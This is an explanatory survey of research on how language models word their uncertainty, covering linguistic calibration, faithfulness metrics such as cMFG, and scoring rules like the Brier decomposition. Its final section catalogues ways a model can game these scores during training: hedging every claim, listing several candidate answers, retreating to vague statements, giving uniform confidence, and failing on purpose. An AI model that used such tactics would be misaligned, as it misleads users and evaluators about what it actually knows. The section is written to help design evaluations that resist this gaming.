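*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration by the forecasts a reader makes after reading a paragraph, because the paragraph itself has no single level of confidence and isn't simply right or wrong. The reader later meets a related question and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if those probabilities are calibrated. In the simplest version of the definition, when the reader gives the most likely answer a probability of 60%, that answer should be right 60% of the time.

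This definition covers any way of expressing doubt. "Either Paris or Rome" and "probably Rome, though some sources disagree" both lead a reader to assign probabilities to the possible answers, and the evaluator can score those probabilities without deciding what each phrase means. But calibration then depends on the reader. A paragraph can be well calibrated for someone who takes "probably" to mean 75% and badly calibrated for someone who takes it to mean 55%.

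The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, in two stages:

1. **Learning to hedge.** The base model wrote many paragraphs in response to the same request. A stronger model, Claude 2, merged them into one paragraph whose confidence statements reflected how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, the summary would express about 90% confidence in it. The researchers then trained the base model to write such summaries directly.
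2. **Learning from a reader's forecasts.** The model wrote paragraphs on topics taken from trivia questions. A second pair of models stood in for the reader, one listing the possible answers that a paragraph offered and the other giving each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.

Suppose the question is who hosted the 1960 Olympics. If the paragraph leads the reader to give Rome a 60% probability, the reward is ln 0.6, or −0.51. If it states without hedging that Paris was the host and the reader gives Rome only 1%, the reward is −4.61. The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, so the model gets the highest average reward when its text leads the reader to accurate probabilities. The researchers also penalized the model for drifting too far from the first-stage model, to keep it from exploiting the stand-in reader's mistakes.

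The calibrated model had a significantly lower ECE than a version of the same model trained only to be correct, and it was at least as accurate. This held both with simulated readers and with people, who were told to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. The gain in calibration carried over to science and biomedical questions. The calibrated model's ECE was similar to that of several GPT-4 set-ups, although GPT-4 has far more factual knowledge.

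A model that always expresses the same confidence can score perfectly on ECE and still be useless, so Band and colleagues also drew reliability diagrams, which plot the share of correct answers against the confidence expressed. A constant-confidence model would appear as a single point. Their model's points covered a wide range of confidence and lay close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy.

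They also had it write biographies of 500 people, a task it hadn't trained for, and checked each claim separately. A biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne begins "I believe Rory Byrne is a renowned British engineer". Byrne is South African, so the claim is false, but whether it counts against the model depends on how often its other "I believe" claims are true. The calibrated models beat the comparison models on both ECE and accuracy in this task. The researchers attribute part of the gain in accuracy to the calibrated models making more vague claims, which are easier to get right.

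These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the model is old and small. The experiment also does not show how well the method works for hedge words, since many of the model's confidence statements were percentages.

### What has followed

Later work has kept the aim but mostly attaches confidence to claims directly. *LoVeC* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to train models to state their confidence in long answers, and reports that the skill carries over to short ones. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has a model break its reasoning into atomic claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and trains the model to match those numbers to whether the claims are true. The calibrated model can then abstain by leaving its least certain claims out of the final answer.

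These approaches require access to the model's parameters. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* instead corrects the wording after the answer is written. It estimates how confident an answer sounds and adjusts that figure using past results. For example, if answers that sounded 90% sure were right 70% of the time, it would reword such an answer with hedges from its lexicon that convey about 70% confidence. Across five open models, this reduced calibration error by up to 58%.

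The same paper proposes a score for single answers, because two sets of answers can have the same ECE while individual readers come away with quite different impressions. It treats readers' interpretations of a hedge as a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, then adds 1 to α if the claim was true or to β if it was false. The score is

(α + β) × KL(updated distribution ‖ original distribution),

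where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A higher score means that the truth should surprise readers more. In the paper's tests, wrong answers that readers would agree sounded confident averaged 2.93, and unconfident right answers averaged about 0.4 to 0.55.

The score can favor ambiguous hedges. For example, suppose two hedges both convey 60% on average, but readers largely agree about the first (α = 6, β = 4) and disagree about the second (α = 1.2, β = 0.8). If the claim is false, the first hedge scores 0.71 and the second 0.56. If it is true, they score 0.32 and 0.26. Lower is better, so the ambiguous hedge wins in both cases, and developers who trained a model on this score alone might end up with hedges that readers can't interpret.

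### How well current models hedge

Most of this work involves training or prompting models to express confidence. People who use chatbots mostly see the hedges that models produce unprompted, and Sadi and colleagues measured those. They tested five open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They instructed the models only to give accurate and concise answers.

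The 142 questions came from existing benchmarks, with 78 on general knowledge and 64 on specialist topics or common misconceptions. Each had a complete version and a version with a key detail missing. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?", for instance. Two raters sorted the wording of the answers into three levels:

- **Hedged:** the answer contains a phrase such as "I think" or "might".
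- **Qualified:** the answer contains a milder word such as "likely" or "generally", or is a plain statement.
- **Assertive:** the answer contains a word such as "definitely".

Of the wrong answers, 75.3% were not classed as "hedged", though a few of these may have contained the word "likely". Hedged answers were wrong more often than the others (64.0% against 40.2%), so a hedge was some indication of an error. But the models hedged so rarely that this was little help in finding the errors.

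AUROC here is the chance that, in a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one has the more doubtful wording, with ties counted as half. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If answers are classed only as hedged or unhedged, only the wrong answer is hedged in 22% of pairs, only the right answer is hedged in 8%, and the other 70% are ties. That gives an AUROC of 0.22 + 0.35, or 0.57. Using all three levels, Sadi and colleagues got 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

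Incomplete questions don't explain this, because the pattern also holds for complete ones. On those, the models hedged 22.3% of wrong answers and 8.2% of right ones, which again gives about 0.57. Removing the key detail raised the error rate from 39.1% to 52.0%, not counting the third of cases in which the models asked for clarification or declined. Yet the models hedged their wrong answers only slightly more often (27.3%), a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or said what the model had assumed.

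The study doesn't report an ECE, but its figures allow a rough estimate. They imply about 200 hedged answers, of which 36% were right, and about 970 unhedged ones, of which 60% were right. If hedged answers count as 60% confident and unhedged answers as 100%, the ECE is about 37 points, and the unhedged answers account for nearly nine-tenths of it. This counts "likely" as complete confidence, which is too harsh, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. Even so, misplaced hedges contribute much less to the error than missing ones.

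Gemma 4 31B left 61% of its errors unhedged, and Nemotron 3 Super left 83%. All five models tested are open, and the leading commercial models might do better. The test was also unusually hard. Fourteen of the questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models couldn't see, and the models got nearly all of those wrong when they tried to answer.

Hedges can track accuracy much better than this. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), which is about systems that combine retrieved documents with a model's own knowledge, groups claims from the model's own knowledge by the words that came with them:

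| Wording | Qwen: claims | Qwen: right | Llama: claims | Llama: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| None of these | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

Both models put the three levels in the right order, with wide gaps between them. The smallest group has 99 claims, so chance could move its figure by about 9 points either way, which isn't enough to change the order.

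The paper checks only the order of the hedges and doesn't calculate an ECE, because the words have no agreed numerical values. Judged by values from surveys of readers, the hedges seem to express too much confidence. People tend to take "believe" and "likely" to mean around 70%, but only 42% to 51% of the claims hedged with those words were right. An evaluator who accepts the survey values would want both models to say "possibly" where they now say "likely". The Qwen model used none of the hedges in two-thirds of its answers.

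### Keeping confident errors apart from doubtful ones

A simpler reform is to report hedged errors separately, without judging whether each hedge was justified. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, much as Yona and colleagues do, that "hallucination" should mean only errors that a model states without expressing doubt. They classify both "I am not sure but maybe..." and "I don't know" as expressed uncertainty.

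Researchers seem to support distinguishing hallucination from uncertainty more often than they do it in their own work. The paper audits 91 studies with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and finds that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 lead authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should make the distinction, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

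Grouping expressed uncertainty with confident errors can make a hallucination detector look better than it is, because much of its measured performance can come from flagging answers in which the model already expressed doubt. Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty, using questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had failed to answer correctly. The detectors' average score was highest for expressed uncertainty, at 0.61, compared with 0.54 for confident errors that no rephrasing could fix and 0.43 for those that some rephrasing did fix.

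How much doubt a model expresses depends heavily on whether it is asked to. The researchers asked the models each question in many different ways. When all the instructions simply asked for an answer, expressed uncertainty made up 2% of the failures and persistent confident errors made up 36%. After the researchers added one instruction telling the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, expressed uncertainty rose to 32% of the failures and persistent confident errors fell to 4%.

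The labels behind this apparently dramatic improvement describe questions, not individual answers. A failure counts as expressed uncertainty if the model never answers correctly and expresses doubt under at least one version of the prompt, so a user who asked the original question might still have received a wrong, unhedged "Paris". If a model first says "I'm not sure, maybe Paris" and gets the answer right after a rephrasing, the question counts as a hallucination despite the hedge. The categories are useful for studying what a model knows, but to measure what users are told, an evaluator should label the answer the user sees.

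Counting hedged errors separately does not show whether there are too many of them. A model that answers every question with "I'm not sure, but maybe..." makes no confident errors, so an evaluator also needs to check the calibration of the hedged claims.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact assessed chatbot answers from the user's perspective in its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the answers to 22 of the questions. One of their five criteria, transparency, covers whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limitations. Another is whether it recognises that its information may be out of date.

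The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, but they sometimes presented old information as current or described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Adding "I think" would do little to fix either fault. The reader needs to know that a rule applies only in England, or that a figure dates from last year, and these qualifications change what the answer claims. A calibration score would show that too many of the unhedged claims were false, but not which qualification was missing.

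Full Fact's design is better for finding such faults than for measuring calibration. Asking one question daily for ten weeks produces 70 answers, but they mostly test the same piece of knowledge, so 22 questions are too few to check several levels of confidence. Unlike a single round of questions, daily repetition does show whether a chatbot that sounds sure one day will give the same answer the next.

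## Checking hedges against the model's own confidence

A second way to check a hedge is to compare it with the model's own confidence instead of with the facts. If a chatbot answers the same question with "It was Paris" one day and "It was Rome" the next, its confidence was lower than its wording implied. An evaluator can tell this without knowing which city is right.

Yona and colleagues propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations and treating suitably hedged errors as hypotheses. Their proposal relies on comparing a model's hedges with its own confidence. They draw an analogy to doctors, who don't have to know everything to be trusted but should make clear which diagnoses are certain and which are guesses.

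### What it costs to remove errors by abstaining

Yona and colleagues start from the view that models have become more accurate mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at detecting which facts they lack. They conjecture that models may never be able to separate their right answers from their wrong ones perfectly.

To estimate how much this hurts the performance of a model that can only answer plainly or abstain, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew the confidence in right answers from one Beta distribution (α = 1.8, β = 1), which leans high, and the confidence in wrong answers from another (α = 1, β = 1.3), which leans low but overlaps heavily with the first. They then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so that bad calibration couldn't explain the result. They made the model abstain below a confidence threshold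 and raised the threshold until wrong answers fell from 25% of all questions to 5%.

At the simulated model's AUROC of 0.71, this discarded 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss would still be about 28%. Per 100 questions, that means:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstaining | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Errors cut to 5%, AUROC 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 |
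| Errors cut to 5%, AUROC 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 |

The loss becomes negligible only at an AUROC of about 0.95, and Yona and colleagues know of no method that comes close to this on questions that require a lot of knowledge. One set of experiments they cite averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, and another found only 0.68 to 0.72 for biographies written by GPT-4o mini. These experiments used older models, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

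The 5% target is a share of all questions. Of the 41 answers left in the second row, 5 are wrong, which is about 12%. To bring that figure down to 5% with these distributions, the model would have to discard about 97% of its right answers. A model that started with only 10% errors and the same overlap would lose 20% of its right answers in getting to 5%. Learning more facts therefore reduces the share of right answers a model loses by abstaining, even if it gets no better at spotting its own errors.

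One objection is that models may contain a usable signal of truth that researchers haven't learned to read yet. Yona and colleagues welcome the search for one, but they doubt that a single representation of truth covers obscure facts. They cite the poor generalisation of probes (small programs that try to detect truthfulness from a model's internal states) and an experiment in which models learned to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules but not to hallucinations. These results are decent evidence that finding such a signal is hard now, but not that it will remain hard.

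Hedging can be justified even if the difficulty is temporary. At an AUROC of 0.71, the 59 abstentions replace 39 right answers and 20 wrong ones. About 66% of the withheld answers were right, which is close to the 70% or so that "I think" probably conveys to readers. If the model had put "I think" in front of all 59, the hedge would have been roughly accurate and the user would have kept the 39 right answers.

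### Measuring faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues call the match between a model's words and its own confidence "faithful uncertainty", and argue that it is a more achievable goal than removing all errors. To hedge faithfully, a model with 60% confidence in the answer "Paris" only has to detect that confidence and choose words that convey about 60%, without determining whether the answer is correct.

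The measure comes from an earlier paper with the same lead author. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, score a response in four steps:

1. A language model acting as judge extracts the claims. A short answer usually has one.
2. The evaluator estimates the model's intrinsic confidence in each claim by asking the same question 20 more times. The confidence is the share of new answers that don't contradict the claim.
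3. The judge rates each claim's decisiveness, which is the probability that a reader would give the claim on the basis of the wording alone.
4. The evaluator takes the gap between decisiveness and confidence, ignoring its direction, and averages it over the claims.

The score for a response is then

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|.

Suppose a model answers "I think it was Paris". When asked 20 more times, it gives 12 answers that are compatible with Paris and 8 that name another city, so its confidence is 12/20, or 0.6. If the judge rates the decisiveness of "I think" at 0.7, the response scores 1 − |0.7 − 0.6| = 0.9. A plain "It was Paris" has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.6. A very doubtful answer with a decisiveness of 0.1 scores 0.5. These scores would be the same whether Paris was right or wrong.

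The second step checks for contradictions rather than differences in wording, because models often add detail. If a model sometimes answers "Hawaii" and sometimes "Honolulu, Hawaii" when asked where Barack Obama was born, the answers differ but don't contradict each other, so they don't indicate uncertainty.

A simple average over questions can give a high score to a model that is usually confident, even if it never hedges. Suppose such a model is 95% confident in 80 of its answers and 25% confident in the other 20. Its average faithfulness is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.81. Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore sort the answers into ten bins by confidence and give every bin equal weight, a measure they call conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). This model's answers fall into two bins, so its score drops to (0.95 + 0.25)/2 = 0.60. A model that never hedges scores 0.5 if its answers cover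 all ten bins evenly.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva treat 0.5 as the baseline for any model whose wording ignores its confidence. They mention answering at a random level of decisiveness as a second strategy that scores 0.5, but this holds only if the model picks at random between complete certainty and complete doubt. Other strategies that ignore confidence do better, as the formula shows for a model whose confidence covers the whole range evenly:

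| How the model words its claims | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Never hedges | 0.50 |
| Random decisiveness, anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.67 |
| "I think" every time (0.7) | 0.71 |
| The same 50% hedge every time | 0.75 |
| Wording always matches confidence | 1.00 |

A score below 0.75 is weak evidence that a model's hedges contain any information. An evaluator also has to check whether the model's answers become more decisive as its confidence rises.

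### What the first tests found

The 2024 study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Gemini on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Their confidence was low enough to warrant hedging, since even the most confident model averaged only about 0.8 on PopQA, the harder set.

Telling the models to hedge when unsure helped a little. Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 on PopQA, the best result in the study, but adding worked examples to its prompt brought its score back down to 0.53. GPT-4 scored no higher than 0.63. Decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated, and a model that wrote "I think" every time could have matched the best score.

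These results are now dated, and the judge behind them may be unreliable. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) added hedges that people had already rated to 300 answers, then compared several judges' scores with those ratings. The 2024 method's scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with the ratings, compared with 0.67 for the best replacement.

### Prompting and training models to hedge faithfully

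*MetaFaith* used the better judge to test 16 models on 10 datasets. When the models were not asked to express uncertainty, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Choosing the best of several simple requests for each model and dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62, and no single wording was best for every model.

The researchers then tried a system prompt that described the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges. On PopQA, this raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to 0.73. Prompts with the examples but no mention of self-awareness still produced at least half of the improvement.

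Methods for matching confidence to the facts did little to improve faithfulness, and some reduced it. One method, which prompts a model to recall facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence, lowered GPT-4o mini's score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21. Evaluators can't assume that improving one kind of calibration improves the other.

Training can go further than prompting, but the hedges in the training data must match the particular model's confidence. A fixed set of hedged answers will train some models to express doubt about things they reliably get right. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, avoided this by building the training data from each model's own answers. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and estimated the model's confidence in each answer from the other nine. They then added a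 hedge from a fixed table, in which "possible" stands for 40–55%, "likely" for 55–70% and "certain" for more than 90%, and trained the model on the results.

OLMo2 13B, an open model, improved from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA and did almost as well on two other question sets. The share of its responses that contained the right answer fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA and from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions.

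The lowest-confidence phrases in the table are hard to grade because they read as denials. The table assigns "almost impossible" to confidence of 10–20% and "impossible" to anything lower, and 54% of the trained model's PopQA answers used one of these two phrases. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model sometimes replied "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us". Read literally, this denies that Michell was the director, but the faithfulness score treats it as a very doubtful claim that he was. The accuracy check only looks for the right name somewhere in the response, so it would mark "It is impossible that Rome hosted the Games" as correct if the expected answer were Rome. "I don't know, but my best guess is Rome" would convey the same low confidence without seeming to deny the answer.

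The highest scores so far come from Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Their method trains a model to put a confidence figure on each sentence and rewards it when the figures match the consistency of its answers. The model must also predict how well its figures match. If a response is better than average, an accurate prediction increases the weight that training gives it. A second model then replaces the figures with hedges. These are average scores over ten datasets:

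| Model | Before | With a *MetaFaith* prompt | After Eikema's training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | – | 0.61 | – | – |

Accuracy rose slightly for Qwen3-8B, from 55% to 57%, whereas Eikema's training cut it to 38%. Two small models ended up hedging more faithfully than much larger ones, which suggests that faithful hedging depends more on training than on size.

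Liu and colleagues also changed the metric. The original cMFG behaves oddly when a model's confidence falls into only a few of the ten bins. *MetaFaith* reports a score of 0.00 for Gemini 2.0 Flash on one dataset, which could only happen if most of the bins were empty. The new version, cMFG*, averages only over the range of confidence the model uses. This makes the score more stable, but it also raises the score a model can get by always conveying the same confidence. If a model's confidence always lies between 60% and 100%, it can score 0.9 by conveying 80% every time. The reinforcement learning results don't seem to depend on this, because the trained models stayed faithful at every level of confidence, including the lowest.

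### Do models use hedges in their own way?

All these scores are based on how people interpret hedges. But a model might use "perhaps" for claims it is 90% sure of, and if it did so consistently, the word could still be informative to anyone who knew this. Liu and Cohan tested this possibility in the study that found similar average confidence behind different hedges. They also checked whether the order of the hedges by confidence at least stayed the same across datasets.

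Most of the models Liu and Cohan tested apparently distinguished plain claims from hedged ones but had no stable order for the hedges themselves. When they ranked Qwen3-32B's hedges by confidence on each dataset, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.88, but this counted the absence of a hedge as one of the hedges. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.27, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, was an exception and stayed at about 0.78. For models without a stable order, an evaluator would lose little by putting "possibly" and "probably" in the same category.

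Liu and Cohan also tried a *MetaFaith* prompt on four of the models, and it made the hedges harder to tell apart. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread in confidence between hedges fell from 29% of the average to 13%. This might mean the prompt raises faithfulness scores partly by making models hedge more often, which cMFG rewards, rather than by making them choose better hedges.

### When the model is sure and wrong

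Suppose a model answers "Paris" all 20 times and tells the user "It was Paris". Its faithfulness score is a perfect 1, although the answer is false. Yona and colleagues accept this score. They still count the answer as a hallucination because it is a confident error, but also as an "honest mistake" that only better knowledge can fix, so they also want developers to keep adding knowledge.

An evaluator who adopts the proposal has to consider both the model's confidence and its wording. For a wrong answer, there are four cases:

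| Confidence in Paris | "It was Paris" | "I think it was Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| High | Hallucination, but faithful | Not faithful, and hard to classify |
| Low | Hallucination, and not faithful | Hypothesis, and faithful |

The top right case is awkward because the error is hedged, but the hedge misrepresents the model's own confidence. A grader who sees only the text can't distinguish it from the hypothesis below it. Counting hallucinations strictly by this definition would require resampling at least every hedged error.

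Yona, Aharoni and Geva defend faithfulness with a thought experiment about a model that has learned from conspiracy channels and is certain of some of their claims. If the model had to hedge according to its chance of being right, it would write "I think so, but I'm really not sure" about claims it is certain of, and so misrepresent its own confidence.

That is a good reason not to call the model dishonest, but its users would still be better off with the hedge. Eikema and colleagues concede that faithful answers can still mislead people when the model is misinformed or overconfident. A faithfulness score therefore can't replace a check against the facts. It is most useful for explaining a bad result on that check, because a model that doesn't express its uncertainty needs different training from one that is confident in its wrong answers.

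### Is consistency the same as confidence?

Resampling measures how often a model repeats itself, which may differ from its confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared three estimates of confidence on the same text. The first used the model's next-word probabilities, the second combined such probabilities with the model's internal states, and the third resampled each step of the model's reasoning.

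The three estimates often disagreed. On a set of very hard expert questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had an average confidence of 0.61 by the first estimate, 0.82 by the second and 0.70 by the third. Some of this disagreement may come from how the researchers converted the estimates to a common scale. But the correlation between confidence and the decisiveness of individual steps also varied by estimate, averaging 0.45, 0.21 and 0.16 across models and tasks. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may not have a single signal of uncertainty to put into words. Their evidence comes from long chains of reasoning, and the estimates might agree better on short factual answers.

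The same study shows that hesitant language needn't reflect doubt. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on long worked solutions full of second thoughts and corrections scored 0.46 for decisiveness on graduate-level science questions, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary version. Yet its confidence was no lower on either of the two estimates that Gani and colleagues used for this comparison. An evaluator who took every "wait, maybe" as a sign of uncertainty would underestimate such a model's confidence.

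Yona and colleagues offer a partial answer by defining confidence by behaviour, so that "I am confident" and "I am uncertain" describe how likely the model is to give the same answer if asked again. This definition doesn't require a theory of machine belief. But users mostly want to know whether the answer is true, and repetition is an imperfect guide to that.

They also point out that a model could learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, without drawing on its internal state. Mielke's calibrator judged a chatbot's chance of being right almost as well when given only the question, which shows how well such a shortcut can work. A user may not care how the model arrives at a suitable hedge, but the shortcut would fail on a rare name that the model can answer questions about reliably.

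### Do people want hedged answers?

People may prefer a decisive answer, and a product that hedges constantly may seem incompetent. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal covers factual claims, not creative work, and that a hedge can be as small as a flag on one date or one line of code.

The available evidence doesn't settle whether people prefer hedged answers to plain ones. Human judges preferred *MetaFaith* responses 83% of the time, but the alternative came from a model that was also instructed to express uncertainty. In the reinforcement learning study, people preferred the new hedges to those from Eikema's method about 96% of the time, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. Both comparisons show only that people like some hedges better than others. Preference may also be the wrong test, since Kim's participants trusted a hedging search engine less but answered medical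 questions more accurately with its help.

### Fewer hallucinations by definition

As with the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, a developer could cut the reported figure, say from 30% to 15%, just by no longer counting hedged errors.

Yona and colleagues criticise a similar trick, though they don't answer this objection directly. They write that many claimed reductions in hallucinations come from models that just abstain more. They ask researchers to show that a new method gives more right answers at the same error rate, and to publish the whole curve instead of one favourable point on it. For hedging, the equivalent would be reporting all errors and confident errors side by side. If the 15% figure appeared next to an unchanged 30%, readers could see that the model's wording might have improved but its knowledge had not.

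## How blanket hedging games a score and what prevents it

A hallucination rate can fall because the developer changed the definition or because the model changed its wording. If only confident errors count, a model can reach a rate of zero by putting "I think" in front of every sentence. Blanket hedging like this is one of several ways a model can score well without knowing more or being more honest about doubt. A model can learn any of them without intending to, because training reinforces whatever earns a high score.

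| Strategy | Rule it exploits | Main remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging every claim | Hedged errors cost little or nothing | Charge for hedged errors, and give true plain claims more credit | Observed in image captions, predicted for factual questions |
| Listing several candidates | A right answer counts wherever it appears | Require one answer | Observed in search queries, predicted for factual questions |
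| Retreating to safe, general statements | Errors count but missing detail doesn't | Score relevance and omissions | Observed in long answers and captions |
| Giving every answer the same confidence | The evaluator measures only calibration | Measure discrimination | Observed |
| Failing on purpose at 0% confidence | The training reward covers only calibration | Reward right answers too | Observed |
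| Hedging by topic or by rare names | The test mixes easy and hard topics | Compare claims within a topic | Observed in error detectors, predicted for hedges |

### Hedging everything

Suppose a well-calibrated model answers 100 questions. It is 90% sure of half its answers and 30% sure of the rest, so it gets 45 right in the first half and 15 in the second. A plain right answer earns 1 point, a plain wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention scores 0. The model's total depends on how the rule treats "possibly":

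| Points for "possibly" | Never hedges | Hedges everything | Hedges the doubtful half | Abstains on the doubtful half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a plain claim | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Right 1, wrong 0 | 20 | 60 | 55 | 40 |
| Right 0.6, wrong 0 | 20 | 36 | 49 | 40 |
| Right 0.75, wrong −0.25 | 20 | 35 | 42.5 | 40 |

In the second row, hedged errors carry no penalty and hedged right answers earn full credit, so hedging everything is the best policy. Ignoring hedges, as in the first row, removes that incentive, but it also removes any reason to hedge honestly, and the model scores higher by abstaining on the doubtful half.

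The third row reduces the credit for hedged right answers, which is enough to make selective hedging the best policy. Hedging an answer that is 90% likely to be right loses 0.36 points in credit on average and avoids only 0.1 points in penalties. But a hedged guess still can't lose points. The fourth row penalizes hedged errors, so a hedged guess with less than a 25% chance of being right loses points on average.

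A scoring rule that gives hedged claims partial credit needs to give extra credit for true claims stated without a hedge, so that models are discouraged from hedging what they know. It also needs to penalize hedged errors, to discourage models from making wild guesses and hedging them.

Image captioning provides some evidence that training can produce excess hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a model to write long captions, using a judge model that compared each caption with a reference caption and checked the differences against the image. The judge's instructions already treated a hedge as an error if the image was clear. The researchers also multiplied the reward by

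exp(−*c* × max(0, number of hedges − free allowance)).

The number of hedges allowed without penalty grows with the length of the caption, and each hedge beyond that reduces the reward by the same proportion. The model trained with this penalty used 0.89 hedge phrases per 100 words, compared with 1.75 when trained without it, or about two hedges instead of four in a 250-word caption. These figures don't show how much the model hedged before training.

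The penalty hardly affected the captions otherwise. Errors per caption fell from 1.60 to 1.52, and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. But the penalty applies whether or not a hedge is justified, which is acceptable for captions because most of the details are visible in the image. On a benchmark of obscure facts, a model might need more hedges than the allowance permits to express its uncertainty accurately, and the penalty would encourage it to state guesses as facts.

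### Listing candidates and retreating to safe statements

*CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites users' video searches. In a pilot, it learned to add clauses naming several things the user might have meant. Its reward came from a relevance model that slightly favours shared words. The broader rewrites therefore better matched the videos users had clicked on, while the scores for videos they had ignored barely changed. The developers responded by penalizing length.

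A grader that accepts the right answer anywhere in a response can be gamed in a similar way, by listing several candidates. A length penalty would do little to prevent this, because "Paris or Rome" is already short. *SimpleQA Verified* uses a rule that works better: a response must eventually commit to one candidate. The drawback is that a list of two cities, one of them right, earns no more than "I don't know", although it is much more informative to the user.

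An evaluation can avoid rewarding long lists of possible answers by scoring the probability that a response gives to the right one. Under the logarithmic score, a response that splits its confidence evenly between two cities gets ln 0.5, or −0.69, if one of them is right. A response that splits it evenly among ten gets −2.30. Longer lists therefore score lower without a separate rule against them.

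A model can also avoid errors by saying things that are true but not very useful. When Chen and colleagues rewarded factual precision alone, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding a reward for detail lowered this to 36.9%, because the model padded its answers. A reward for relevance raised it to 54.4%, and precision was still 23 points above the original model's. Putting more weight on detail brought some of the padding back.

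*ClaimDiff-RL* also found that captions became much shorter and left out more when the judge gave each one a single overall score, even though the judge was told to consider coverage. In the version without a reference caption, the model's score for counting objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1. Judging individual differences and counting omissions as errors largely prevented this. Benchmarks of long factual answers can do the same with a checklist of expected facts.

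### Why calibration doesn't stop blanket hedging

A model that is right 60% of the time and labels every claim "60% sure" has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, so ECE doesn't reveal blanket hedging.

The Brier score, where lower is better, can distinguish a model that hedges every answer equally from one that matches its confidence to its accuracy. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time. The first says "60%" on every answer and scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. The second says "90%" on half its answers and "30%" on the rest, is right at those rates, and scores 0.15.

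In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate them, an evaluator groups the answers by stated confidence.

- **Reliability** is the average squared gap between a group's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. It measures calibration, and despite the name, lower is better.
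- **Resolution** is the average squared gap between the share right in each group and the share right overall. It measures how far the groups differ, so higher is better.
- **Uncertainty** is the share of all answers that are right multiplied by the share that are wrong. It doesn't depend on the stated confidence at all.

| What the model says | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
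|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "60%" | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| "90%" or "30%", correctly | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| "100%" or "50%" for the same two groups | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.175 |

The first two models differ only in resolution. The third is overconfident in both groups and has an ECE of 15 points, so an evaluator looking only at calibration would rank it below the blanket hedger. Its Brier score is much better than the hedger's, as it should be, because users can still tell its good answers from its doubtful ones.

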